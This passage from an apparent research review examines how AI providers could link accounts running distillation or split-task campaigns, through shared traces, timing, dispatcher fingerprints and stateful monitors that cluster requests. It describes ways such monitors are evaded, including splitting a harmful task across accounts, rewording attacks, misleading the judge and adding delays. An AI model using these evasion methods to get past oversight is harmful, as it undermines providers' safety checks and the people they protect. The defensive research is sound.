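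The labels are still weak ground truth, because Twitter did not fully explain how it found the accounts. If it used shared links or retweets, the test partly measures how well the method repeats Twitter's own search, and any operation that avoided those traces may be missing from the labels. The dataset also contains far fewer tweets per account for the comparison group. The 5,191 accounts in the Chinese operation had posted about 2,700 tweets each, while the dataset held an average of 46 for each ordinary user, because its compilers had collected no more than 100 per user. Accounts with more tweets have more chances to share a trace, so some of the apparent success may come from differences in tweet count.

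Luceri and colleagues also trained a classifier on the labelled networks, and its precision reached about 0.96. A provider could do the same only if it had already caught enough campaigns to train on, and new campaigns might still look different. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that coordination networks can reliably separate familiar kinds of campaign from ordinary Twitter activity, but perform worse on campaigns unlike those in the training data and on legitimate communities.

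### The traces an AI provider holds

An AI provider holds many private records besides payment details. After a security breach at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, OpenAI told customers that the breach had not exposed chats, API requests (those a customer's software sends directly to the model), usage data, payment details or government IDs, among other records. Many of these records can supply traces that link accounts, but any of those traces could have an innocent explanation.

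| Record | Traces it could supply | Innocent accounts that might share them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-up details | Phone number, recovery email, government ID | One person's work and private accounts |
| Payments | Card, billing address | Staff using a company card, customers of one reseller |
| Connections | Network address, device, client software | People in one office or university, users of one private network |
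| Requests | Prompt template, language, invented persona, target address | Users of one app, students with the same assignment |
| Files and tool calls | File contents, file names, commands, server names | Contributors to the same open-source project |
| Answers | Text or code written for one account that another account pastes in | Colleagues, readers of a published answer |

Companies have disclosed using some of these traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns in which, according to Anthropic, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected Claude's outputs to train their own models. Anthropic identified the companies behind the accounts partly by correlating network addresses and examining request metadata, the technical details sent with each request. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek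 and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. This is good evidence that private records help to show who runs a group of accounts, but weaker evidence that they first revealed the group. Anthropic is most explicit about the DeepSeek campaign, in which it found shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing across the accounts.

The content of requests can reveal a group too. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese, repeatedly asked for posts in English and Chinese, and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. The invented American identities make this combination unusual, since millions of people write to ChatGPT in Chinese and many ask for English text. Pacheco and colleagues recommend combining traces to reduce false positives, because strangers are less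 likely to match on several at once.

A provider also lacks some evidence that a social media company would have. It does not normally see what customers do with its answers, so it may have the draft of a post without knowing where, or whether, anyone published it. Some of its private records may also be incomplete. Anthropic says the distillers reached Claude partly through other companies' cloud platforms, where the cloud company rather than Anthropic presumably holds the payment details.

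### Repeated requests create edges

The method suits campaigns that repeat similar requests. Anthropic gives an example prompt, similar to those the distillers used, that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data and transparent reasoning. The prompt isn't suspicious by itself, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. If 300 accounts share one template, projection joins every pair of them, creating 44,850 edges. A group this dense stands out even if many of its edges are missing.

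Because the wording varied, the provider would have to match similar prompts as well as identical ones. Many social media studies do the same with posts, counting two as a shared trace if their texts are similar enough to pass a threshold.

Rarity weighting causes a different problem in very large campaigns, because a campaign's own accounts make its traces common. Among a million accounts, a template found on two accounts has a TF-IDF weight of 13.1. The weight falls to 8.1 if the template is on 300 accounts and to 3.9 if it is on 20,000, not far above the 2.3 of a trace shared by a tenth of all customers. Anthropic found one proxy network, a business that resells access to AI models, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. At that size, a template is easy to notice because so many accounts use it, but the analyst has to distinguish it from the template of a popular app.

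That network also mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The extra requests lengthen each account's list of traces, which lowers the cosine similarity between accounts but doesn't change Newman's sum. Moonshot's accounts were harder to connect because they were of several types and reached Claude by different routes, so records of how they were set up would have had less in common.

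### When a divided task leaves an edge

Suppose an operator divides a job among six accounts. One asks how to read a server log, another wants a program that sorts files by date, and a third needs a polite email to an IT department. If no two requests share a trace, every similarity is zero and the network consists of six separate points. Lowering the threshold cannot help because there are no weak edges to recover. The accounts can be linked only through traces left by the job they share or by the operator who runs them.

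Pieces of one job may concern the same target. If only three accounts in a million have mentioned a server, its name has a TF-IDF weight of 12.7, almost as much as the rare traces in the earlier example. A provider could extract server names and network addresses from requests and tool calls and treat them like shared links on Twitter. This is an inference from how the method works, and apparently nobody has published a test of it on divided tasks. The link would also be partial, because an account that writes a general-purpose tool need not mention the target. The target's own staff, or a security firm they have hired, may mention it more often than the intruder does.

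There is some experimental evidence that shared files can help link accounts. The hacking exercises that Brown and colleagues divided among agents often concerned one file. Of the nine jobs they print from an exercise on analysing a single program, seven name that program's file. Their monitor grouped requests by embedding, which reflects file names along with everything else in the request, and did not build a network of files. When the people attacking the monitor changed file names or vocabulary, the pieces of an attack could end up in separate groups, which delayed review. File names and wording therefore seem to have helped hold the groups together, although the experiment does not separate their effects.

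The link may be weaker outside such exercises. Each exercise had its own small set of files, while a real operation can involve hundreds. Unrelated programmers also often use generic names such as "script.sh". A fingerprint of a file's contents would be a better trace than its name, because renaming the file doesn't change the fingerprint and unrelated files almost never share one. Fingerprints, too, are untested on divided tasks.

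Payment and network traces do not depend on what the accounts request, so a shared card or address can connect accounts even when they send different prompts. Anthropic's experience with DeepSeek shows that real operators sometimes leave such traces, but that campaign repeated its requests, so applying the finding to divided tasks is again an inference. The espionage group of 2025 hid where its traffic came from, which would have removed or confused the network trace.

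These traces identify whoever supplies the accounts, who may not be the person using them. Accounts from one reseller can share cards and addresses even though their users don't know one another. A provider that found such a cluster could justifiably close it for fraud. But if it pooled the cluster's requests to look for a task split across accounts, it would be combining the work of many strangers, and a large enough set of unrelated technical questions may well include some that look like pieces of an attack.

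An AI provider may be able to link accounts through the answers it wrote, a kind of trace with no close equivalent on social media. If the operator uses one account's answer in a request from another account, the same text appears in both records. The provider could store fingerprints of short passages from its answers and search for them in new requests. A match would also show which account had the text first, and a chain of matches could show the order of the work. Passwords and other values that a model uncovers during an intrusion would be especially strong traces, because they would rarely appear in unrelated accounts.

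Linking accounts by reused answers is still only an idea, but experiments by Brown and colleagues suggest that such reuse could occur. For some jobs, their supervising model had an agent draw conclusions from what earlier agents had produced. Brown and colleagues did not measure whether the earlier text reappeared or whether it could link the accounts. The text would not reappear if the operator combined the answers on their own computer, as the supervising model did for much of this work. Colleagues who share code and people who copy a published answer would also produce matches, so the provider would still need to give rare passages more weight.

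Divided tasks can also involve repetition, because an operator may reword a piece slightly and try again when a model refuses it. Brown and colleagues found that people attacking their monitor reused variants of an attack after switching to new user IDs, and that the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. This happened with ordinary jailbreaks as well as divided tasks. Repetition is the best-tested of the links, though the traffic was simulated and the monitor compared meanings, not account records. It would connect accounts that tried the same piece, but not necessarily accounts that worked on different pieces.

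A single type of trace is unlikely to link every account in a campaign. One pair of accounts might share a card, another a target and a third a file. A network built from cards alone would find only the first pair, but one that combines all three traces could connect the whole campaign through accounts that belong to more than one pair. The results on Twitter support combining traces, since the merged network was more consistent than any of the five separate ones.

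If types of trace are merged so that an edge of any type can join two accounts, the false edges of every type accumulate, and a single false edge can connect an innocent group to a guilty one. Iannucci and colleagues object that merging also lets a lot of irrelevant activity of one type hide real coordination of another. They keep each type of trace in a separate layer and look for groups across the layers. Their method outperformed earlier ones on labelled influence campaigns, but accounts in such a campaign often match on several types of trace at once. In a divided task, each pair of accounts may have only one link, so requiring agreement between layers could remove the few edges that exist.

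Researchers would need records from real divided-task campaigns, including payments and connections, to find out which approach is better. Simulated traffic cannot replace them, because its designers decide how much the cards and addresses overlap. Providers have such records for the campaigns they have caught, but these, like Twitter's labels, would leave out operators whose accounts shared too little for anyone to notice.

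## Testing whether accounts act in coordinated time

A provider can record when each request arrives and when its answer finishes, so it has timing data even for accounts that share no payment card, file or target. Researchers who study social media mostly use timing to strengthen other evidence. Two strangers may well post the same news story in the same month, but two accounts that post the same stories within ten seconds of each other fifty times are probably connected.

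### Choosing a time window

The usual method counts a match between two accounts only if both actions fall within a set time window, so the length of the window determines which similarities become evidence of coordination. Past studies have used windows ranging from one second to a week, and often treated the choice as a technical detail.

*Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested seven time windows, from ten seconds to a day, on 14 influence operations with labelled accounts. It linked accounts that had reposted the same post within the window, then looked for groups. With short windows, groups made up mostly of labelled accounts contained few ordinary users, but some operations rarely produced such groups. These groups appeared in more than 80 percent of windows in the data on Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, but in almost none in the Armenian data. Longer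 windows revealed slower campaigns but also drew in people who had only reposted something popular. The precision figures are inflated for every window length because they exclude windows in which no group had a majority of labelled accounts.

Fixed windows can also separate two actions that happen only a second apart. Overlapping windows should fix this, but they barely changed precision or recall. That may be because Panayiotou and colleagues merged each window with the next before looking for groups, which already removes much of the problem.

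The 2025 method of Iannucci and colleagues, which keeps each type of trace in its own layer, replaces the window with a gradual decay. It weights a match between two actions a time Δt apart by e^(−βΔt) times the weight for rarity. If β is 0.1 per minute, the decay factor is 0.90 for actions one minute apart and 0.05 for actions half an hour apart. For each layer, the method chooses the β that divides the layer's network most clearly into groups, so the analyst does not need to know the campaign's pace beforehand.

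On 26 labelled operations, this method had the best average rank of the 20 methods compared, 3.1, on a measure that gives higher scores to large groups made up mostly of labelled accounts. Part of the advantage comes from combining four types of trace. With retweets alone, its average rank was 5.9, still well ahead of the 11.1 to 13.7 for methods that look for retweets within 10, 30 or 60 seconds. However, a method that compared mentions within fixed windows came second, at 3.4, so a fixed window can work well with the right type of trace.

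Combining evidence from different time windows can create false groups. In *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics*, Weber and Falzon (2021) give an example in which accounts A and B share one link early in the data, and B and C share a different link much later. A merged network puts all three in one group, although A and C are connected only through B.

Weber and Falzon also show that the order of actions helps distinguish leaders from followers. During the 2020 Republican National Convention, three accounts retweeted the same posts as @TrumpWarRoom, an official campaign account, within ten seconds of it. They did so 171 times in four days, always after the campaign account. Weber and Falzon call such accounts cheerleaders, and point out that whoever runs the account they follow may know nothing about them. An undirected edge doesn't record which account acted first, so leader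 and follower look equally suspicious.

### How often strangers coincide

A 30-day month contains 8,640 five-minute windows. Suppose each of two unrelated accounts is active in 40 of them on average, at random. The chance that both are active in a given window is (40 / 8,640)², so the expected number of shared windows is

8,640 × (40 / 8,640)² = 0.19.

Sharing six or more is very unlikely. The number of shared windows approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often rare, independent events occur, which gives a probability of about 4.8 in 100 million. But a million accounts form 500 billion pairs, so about 24,000 innocent pairs would still qualify. (If every account were active in exactly 40 windows, the number would be about 11,400.)

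Raising the threshold to nine shared windows would reduce the expected number of innocent pairs flagged to 0.3. But this estimate assumes that customers work at random times, and real customers do not. If everyone is active only during the same eight hours a day, the 40 active windows fall within only 2,880 windows, and coincidences become far more common.

| When accounts are active | Average shared windows | Innocent pairs sharing six or more | Innocent pairs sharing nine or more |
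| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random, day and night | 0.19 | About 24,000 | 0.3 |
| At random within the same eight hours | 0.56 | About 12.7 million | About 4,200 |

With 12.7 million false edges, the average account has 25, enough to join nearly all customers into one group.

A shared deadline can make even more unrelated accounts look coordinated. Suppose 300 students work on the evening before an assignment is due, and each is active in 20 of that evening's 60 five-minute windows. Two students would share 6.7 windows on average (20 × 20 / 60), so most of the 44,850 pairs in the class would pass a threshold of six on that evening alone.

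A better test would estimate how often two accounts would act at the same time given their usual habits. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) does this by keeping each account's actions and randomly redrawing their times. It measures the average gap between two accounts' actions on the same item, such as a link or hashtag, and compares it with the gaps in 100 redrawn versions. One null model redraws the hour from the account's own habits on that day of the week, which allows for office hours. Another draws from the times at which all accounts acted on the item, which allows for a rush of interest in a popular post. An AI provider would need something like the second model for the student deadline, because the students' usual habits would not predict one unusual evening.

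For most types of trace, how detectable the operation appeared depended on the choice of null model. The search methods also returned groups that were significantly denser than chance even when they failed to find the labelled accounts. A tight cluster in time is therefore weak evidence that the analyst has found the right accounts.

The size of the campaign matters too. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä derive conditions for detecting k coordinated accounts among n. For a search through every possible group, the average signal per pair has to exceed about

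2 × √(log(n / k) / (k − 1)).

The formula holds for very large populations, but it gives a rough sense of how much harder small groups are to detect. Among a million accounts, the signal between each pair would need to be roughly four times as strong to detect a group of 30 as to detect a group of 300. A task split across accounts may use fewer than ten.

Combining timing with other traces reduces the problem. If several types of trace are independent and equally informative, the signal needed in each falls with the square root of their number, so using four types halves it. A rare trace also reduces the number of comparisons. If 50 accounts share one, they form only 1,225 pairs, and even under the eight-hour schedule the expected number of innocent pairs with six shared windows is 0.03. However, the timing and the other trace must be independent. Colleagues in one office share both a network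 address and working hours, so their timing adds little evidence beyond the address.

### Lockstep at Facebook

Facebook used timing in this way at very large scale to find accounts inflating the popularity of its pages. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes the system, which searches for groups of at least n accounts and m pages where every account Liked each page within a short period. Each page has its own period, so a group that waits a month between pages can still be detected. The working version also allows for accounts that miss some of the pages.

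The effect, which Beutel and colleagues call multi-user rate limiting, is to limit how fast a whole group can act. In their illustration, n is 20 accounts, m is five pages and the period is a week. Facebook kept its real settings secret. An operator who attacks pages one after another can use every account on the first four, but on each further page no more than 19 accounts can act in any week, however many the operator owns. Limiting individual accounts could not achieve this, since no single account does much.

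Facebook's staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters from February 2013 and found that all of them were deceptive. Because the sample is small, up to about one in eight clusters overall could still have been flagged by mistake. In 13 of the 22, the cause was a malicious browser extension, so many of the accounts presumably belonged to real people who did not know what their browsers were doing. Accounts that an AI provider finds acting in lockstep may likewise have been stolen from owners who are themselves victims.

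A successor, SynchroTrap, covered actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, explain how it works:

1. Two actions match if they involve the same network address or the same target, and occur within a window such as an hour.
2. The system measures the similarity of two accounts by the Jaccard coefficient of their actions, usually over a week.
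3. It joins pairs above a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster.
4. It discards clusters with fewer than 200 accounts, because nearly all accounts in larger ones had turned out to be malicious.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff inspected random samples and confirmed at least 99 percent of the detections in each of five uses. About 1.9 million of the accounts had escaped Facebook's other defences, although two of the uses had no earlier system to compare with. Over more than ten months of deployment, SynchroTrap caught an average of about 274,000 accounts a week, but the number it missed is unknown.

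These are the best results for timing in this literature, but SynchroTrap also relied on accounts sharing an address or target, which serves the same purpose as the rare trace. Its cut-off at 200 accounts removes small coincidences. Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers act in loose synchrony because they rent machines for limited periods and sell popularity to customers with deadlines. Someone who copies a model in bulk probably faces similar pressures, but someone who splits one job among six accounts may not, and the cut-off would discard their cluster anyway. SynchroTrap also took hours to process each day's data and about 15 more to combine a week's, so it found campaigns after the fact.

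### When one account's action prompts another's

Counting shared windows treats two accounts symmetrically. A point-process model instead describes how likely each account is to act at each moment, given what has happened so far. A common type is the Hawkes process, in which, as *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) explains, each event temporarily makes further events more likely. With several accounts, the rate at which account i acts at time t can be written as

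λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼ e^(−β(t − s)),

where μᵢ is the account's normal rate and the sum runs over every earlier action, by account j at time s. The number αᵢⱼ measures how strongly j's actions prompt i's. Suppose B normally sends one request an hour, α is 9 per hour and β is 1 per minute. Just after A acts, B's rate jumps to ten an hour, and a minute later it has fallen to about 4.3. If A does not respond to B in the same way, the model has found a direction as well as a link.

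Modelling a million accounts would require a trillion values of α. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced AMDN-HAGE, which avoids this by learning an embedding for each account. One neural network uses the embeddings to predict activity, and a second component sorts the accounts into hidden groups. The model uses only account names and the times of their activity. *COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Campaigns and Social Media Narratives* (2021) applied AMDN-HAGE to Twitter, where it separated two small suspicious groups from the other accounts.

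AMDN-HAGE came 15th of the 20 methods in the 2025 comparison by Iannucci and colleagues. They were testing their own method against it, but the result still suggests that account names and times carry less information than times attached to particular links or hashtags. The influence these models estimate is also only statistical, so if a news alert reaches account A a few seconds before account B every morning, A will appear to prompt B.

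### Turn-taking in AI traffic

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) now provides a serious test of timing on AI traffic. It covers distillation and services that relay other people's requests through a pool of accounts. Software that spreads requests over many accounts needs a rule for choosing the next one, and Khilar calls the code that applies this rule the dispatcher. Each account appears in the records as a key, the credential that a program sends with its requests.

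The accounts in such a pool tend to take turns. A worker (one running copy of the client program) normally sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends another, perhaps with a different key. If eight workers share 40 keys, at most eight keys are busy at once, and the total number of open requests stays steady while individual keys switch on and off. Khilar measures this by dividing the variance of that total by the sum of the variances for each key. Independent users give a ratio of about 1. Eight workers that are each busy 80 percent of the time and choose among 40 keys at random give about 0.2. If activity is grouped into five-minute windows, the same keys could look active simultaneously, because each may be used several times in every window.

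The method works best when another alarm has already identified part of the pool. Given a fifth of the keys, it ranked the rest within 20 minutes, with AUCs of 0.92 to 1.00 for several types of dispatcher. It did so both on a server with 742 keys and in a commercial service's records of 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts, where Khilar had inserted artificial pools. The method did worse on other dispatchers, with AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.74 for one that kept each key for a minute.

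Without a starting point, timing was much less reliable. A blind search of the commercial records failed to find the inserted pools that used keys in rotation. When Khilar tested random groups of accounts from those records, the test flagged up to 4 percent of them, which would leave a provider testing many groups with a lot of flags to check. Khilar also writes that timing reveals shared machinery but not its purpose. One of the pools that the method ranked perfectly was an imitation of a legitimate company spreading its work over ten keys.

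### Hand-offs in a divided task

A campaign that promotes a message needs many accounts to act within a limited period, because a burst of activity makes the message visible. When a task is divided among accounts, the pieces need at most to be done in a certain order. An agent that analyses stolen data has to wait until another agent has obtained it, but it can start a second or a week later. Some pieces can be done in any order, such as the questions about the passport and the swimsuit from the woman who wanted to guess her holiday destination.

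If a program runs the whole job, it may well send the next piece as soon as the previous answer arrives. There would then be a short, fairly regular lag between the end of an answer on one account and the start of a request on another. Khilar measures such hand-offs for distillation, but apparently nobody has published a test of whether they can reveal a campaign that splits a task across accounts.

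The nearest evidence comes from one of Khilar's pools, in which agents used one key for a whole episode of work, with pauses for tool calls, before moving to another. The method scored 0.5 on this pool, no better than guessing, even when it started with 30 percent of the keys. Such agents produce few hand-offs, as would an operator who gives each piece of a task to a new account.

In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark they had built to try to link sessions in which one attacker sent hidden instructions to separate agents run by different teams within one organisation. Their method reached an AUC of 0.82 using the pattern of tool calls and the style of the prompts. When they tuned the weights of the three kinds of evidence, the weight for timing came out as zero. But their timing features described the pace within each session, such as the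 gaps between tool calls, not the lag between sessions. The attacks were also variations on the same instructions, so this was closer to a repeated-request campaign. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) uses the order of sessions by giving a language model all the messages in a chronological log, but does not test whether any lag is shorter than chance would explain.

A single hand-off is not enough to link two accounts by timing. If a million accounts each send 100 requests a day, about 5,800 requests begin in any five seconds. The next piece of the task is one of them, and its timing doesn't distinguish it from the rest. Repeated hand-offs between the same two accounts are much easier to detect. For two unrelated accounts at this level of activity, the chance that one starts a request within five seconds of a given answer on the other is about 0.6 percent. The chance that this happens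 after six answers in a row is about 4 in 100 trillion, so such a run would stand out even among the trillion ordered pairs of accounts. But a task split into six pieces across six accounts doesn't produce this repetition, because each pair has at most one hand-off.

The provider would therefore need to find a chain of hand-offs from one account to the next, within a group already linked by some other trace. If 50 such accounts were active at random times and each made 100 requests a day, several chains of five successive hand-offs, each under five seconds, would arise every day by chance. At 20 requests a day per account, one would arise about every five years. Hand-off timing might thus be useful for small groups of accounts with few requests and a rare trace in common, but much less useful for the busy customers of a reseller.

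A provider could also run an experiment that Khilar proposes, delaying the end of randomly chosen answers on one account by a fraction of a second. If requests on another account then start late, and only after the delayed answers, the first account's answers must be triggering them. Shared office hours could not produce this pattern, because the provider chose the delays at random. In Khilar's tests, the main drawback for users was an average delay of 76 milliseconds per answer. However, a client that waited up to two seconds before each request removed the effect in a 36-minute trial.

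The experiment yields too little data when a divided task is short. Five hand-offs allow only 32 sequences of delayed and undelayed answers, so even a perfect match would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. The experiment also assumes that a program sends the next request. A person who reads each answer and decides what to ask next may take minutes or days, and a delay of 150 milliseconds would be too small to detect within that variation.

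## Grouping requests by meaning across accounts

Even if a provider finds no shared payment card, file or timing pattern, it can compare what the accounts ask for. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown and colleagues, May 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether a monitor can catch a task split across accounts. Its monitor clusters requests from all accounts by meaning and looks for clusters that grow more suspicious. Providers already cluster conversations for other purposes (Anthropic's Clio does so to summarise how people use Claude), but this monitor runs as requests arrive and can block them.

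### How the monitor works

Each request goes through up to five steps:

1. A small language model reads the current session and gives the new request a suspicion score, as a standard monitor would.
2. An embedding model turns the request into a list of numbers.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, which is the average of the embeddings in it. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is close enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
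4. If the request looks suspicious, the system stores an excerpt of the session in the cluster, along with the score.
5. If the request or its cluster has gathered enough suspicion, a second language model, the judge, reads the most suspicious excerpts from the cluster and decides whether to allow the request.

In a simplified example with two-number embeddings, a cluster might have its centre at (0.6, 0.8). A new request at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity to the centre of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while one at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the first request would join the cluster and the second would start a new one.

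Grouping requests by meaning lets a monitor combine weak signals from different accounts. If a standard monitor blocks at a score of 0.8, six requests that each score 0.4, sent from six accounts, all get through. If the six fall in one cluster, their combined scores can trigger a review, and the judge then reads them together. The 2025 buffer for single accounts worked similarly, but it grouped requests by user ID instead of subject.

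The judge receives a summary of the cluster and the stored excerpts, each with its score and a session identifier. Its instructions are to check whether the evidence comes from one session or several, and to treat attack steps that recur across sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one. It should block when several sessions together reveal a coherent attack, or when one request contains a concrete attack step and the session already looked suspicious, but not merely because someone mentions vulnerabilities or hacking exercises. According to the instructions, this policy is deliberately cautious and may block legitimate security work.

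Evidence from several sessions may come from one person, or from people who don't know each other. An honest security tester who opens a new session for each part of a job would produce the pattern the judge looks for, and a class of students working on the same hacking exercise might too.

### Why it compares requests with cluster centres

If every request were compared with every other, the number of pairs would grow too quickly, as it does in a coordination network. Comparing each new request only with cluster centres avoids this, because each centre is a single embedding that represents its whole cluster. With 10,000 clusters, placing a new request takes 10,000 comparisons. Rebuilding the clusters by comparing all their centres with one another would take about 50 million. In the simulations, the computation needed for each request and the amount of stored data both grew roughly in proportion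 to the number of clusters.

The judge is the slow step, and most requests never reach it. Brown and colleagues report negligible extra delay for about 99 percent of traffic, which goes through only the suspicion scoring and the search for a cluster.

This saving reduces accuracy, because two related requests can land in different clusters even if they are closer to each other than to either cluster's centre. Suspicion is then split between the two clusters, and neither may accumulate enough to trigger a call to the judge.

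### Comparison with coordination networks

Both methods look for evidence that lies between accounts, but they use similarity for different purposes.

| | Coordination network | Stateful monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it groups | Accounts | Requests |
| What brings two items together | Unusually similar traces | Similar meaning |
| What counts as evidence | The similarity itself | Suspicion scores and the judge's reading of the text |
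| Innocent groups it may flag | Users of one app | People doing the same security work |

In a coordination network, a group of accounts is suspicious because unrelated accounts would rarely be so alike. With the stateful monitor, clusters of similar requests are expected because thousands of customers ask for help with the same programming problems, so the monitor uses similarity only to choose which requests the judge should read together. A popular app that sends one template from thousands of accounts would therefore form a large cluster without raising an alarm, as long as the template scores low for suspicion.

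Similar meaning can also link requests that share no exact trace. One agent might extract the readable text from a program while another records what the program does when it runs. The two requests use different tools and may not name the same file, but both involve reverse engineering, so their embeddings are likely to be closer to each other than to the embedding of a request for a holiday itinerary. Grouping requests this way also brings in everyone else who reverse engineers programs.

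### Results in simulated traffic

The attacks came from hard exercises in Cybench, a collection of security competition problems. A supervising model split each exercise among workers with separate contexts. The supervisor, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten exercises alone, but it solved 37 to 40 percent when it could give pieces to ten GPT-5.2 workers. With 20 workers it solved only 20 percent, which suggests that dividing a job too finely makes it harder to finish, though the difference is only about two exercises out of ten.

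Brown and colleagues mixed these attacks into simulated harmless traffic and compared the stateful monitor with a standard one, using GPT-4.1 mini for the monitoring. The false-positive rates in the table are the shares of harmless conversations that were flagged.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | False-positive rate | Campaign recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Standard | 2.72% | 75.0% |
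| 10 | Stateful | 2.35–3.09% | 81.1–87.2% |
| 100 | Standard | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | Stateful | 1.47% | 65.8% |
| 100 | Standard | 9.01% | 85.0% |
| 100 | Stateful | 4.30% | 85.0% |

The stateful monitor did better at both scales. To catch 85 percent of campaigns among 27,200 harmless conversations, it wrongly flagged about 1,170 of those conversations, compared with about 2,450 for the standard monitor. Its false flags still far outnumbered the 272 harmful conversations in the simulation.

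Brown and colleagues write that the advantage narrows when harmless traffic grows very large. The table shows that detection itself gets harder. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, recall was 87.2 percent at a false-positive rate of 3.09 percent. With a hundred, recall fell to 85.0 percent even though the false-positive rate rose to 4.30 percent. The gap between the monitors is about 6 to 12 percentage points at the smaller scale and 11 at the larger, but the false-positive rates differ, so these figures don't establish a trend. A large provider probably has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the experiment gives little basis for predicting how much of the advantage would remain.

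The stateful monitor also caught attacks sooner. Its TTD₉₉, evidently the 99th percentile of the number of harmful steps before the first flag, was 25.4 at the setting that caught 85 percent of campaigns. A standard monitor that caught 68.3 percent had a TTD₉₉ of 37.2. The reduction of about 30 percent is only approximate because the two figures cover different sets of detected campaigns. Twenty-five harmful steps is still a lot, but a campaign flagged that late counts fully toward campaign recall.

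All these results come from one domain, hacking exercises, which may be unusually easy to group. Each exercise has a "flag", a hidden string that proves the solver has succeeded. In all three split jobs that Brown and colleagues print, at least one worker's instructions mention the flag. A real intrusion has no flag, and its pieces may range from reading technical manuals to writing emails. The pieces of a biology task might be even less alike. Real harmless traffic would also include requests from many professionals whose work resembles the attack, and simulated traffic may contain too few such requests.

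### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Brown and colleagues then had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The attackers produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. Like any customer, they could open new sessions. They could also see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments and clear the monitor's memory, which a provider would not let customers do. They targeted security exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve but weaker models generally could not.

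The exercise exposed two weaknesses. Reworded attacks were scattered across neighbouring clusters. Ambiguous excerpts also stayed in a cluster for too long, so later harmless requests on the same subject kept being judged alongside them, which raised the false-positive rate.

In response, Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to gather evidence from a set of related clusters instead of just one, which should help when an attack is split between clusters. The monitor also removes duplicate excerpts, ranks the rest by suspicion and shows the judge only the top few. Isak and Dressman found that copies of one message can crowd other evidence out of a buffer, which is another reason to remove duplicates.

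The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82 percent) in which attackers planted text to mislead the judge, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. Related activity in other sessions also helped it catch ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers because they had designed it for split tasks. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose as the history grew to a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words), then levelled off.

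The exercise probably exaggerates how much evidence from other sessions helps. Six people made an average of more than 16,000 attacks each on a limited set of problems, so they were bound to repeat themselves. An operator who succeeds on the second attempt leaves much less evidence. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who works hard to disguise a task or has a strong jailbreak can still hide evidence and complete part of the job.

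### Whether the pieces of a task lie close together

The method assumes that pieces of one task have similar embeddings, which later researchers have tested more directly. Standard embedding models learn to match texts by subject, but a monitor needs to match them by purpose. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets and asks separately about the security features of tickets, printing images at home, photos for online listings and resale sites. The subjects of these four questions don't link them to one another.

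Liao and colleagues mixed 2,005 pieces of split tasks, some harmful and some harmless, into 50,000 real user queries. For each piece, they checked whether the nearest query came from the same task. It did 88 percent of the time with MiniLM, a small standard embedding model, and 96 percent after they retrained the model on pairs of pieces from the same task. So even a standard model can often match pieces of the same task when most of the surrounding traffic is unrelated.

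It did much worse when the researchers added five similar-looking queries with other purposes for each piece. The figures fell to 70 percent for the standard model and 77 percent for the retrained one. When the researchers also added pieces of 24 other tasks, the five models tested matched only 51 to 62 percent of harmful pieces to a true partner. The amount of unrelated traffic therefore matters less than the number of people asking about the same subject for other reasons.

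Some of the closeness between pieces comes from shared phrasing, which can arise simply because one model wrote them all. In a separate test without the background traffic, the standard model placed 69 percent of a piece's partners among its ten nearest neighbours, but only 53 percent after another model had rewritten the queries. Retraining raised these figures to 77 and 65 percent.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, call the distance between pieces of one task the semantic gap, and they also train an embedding model to close it. For each harmful piece i, the training minimises

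Lᵢ = −(1 / |P(i)|) × Σ log [exp(zᵢ·zₚ / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / τ)].

Here z is an embedding of length 1, P(i) is the set of other pieces of the same task as request i, and the outer sum runs over its members p. The inner sum runs over every other request j in the training batch, including harmless ones, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains one other piece of the task, with a similarity of 0.3, and one harmless request, with a similarity of 0.5. The loss is then about 2.1. If training moves the similarities to 0.8 for the piece of the task and 0.1 for the harmless request, the loss falls to about 0.001.

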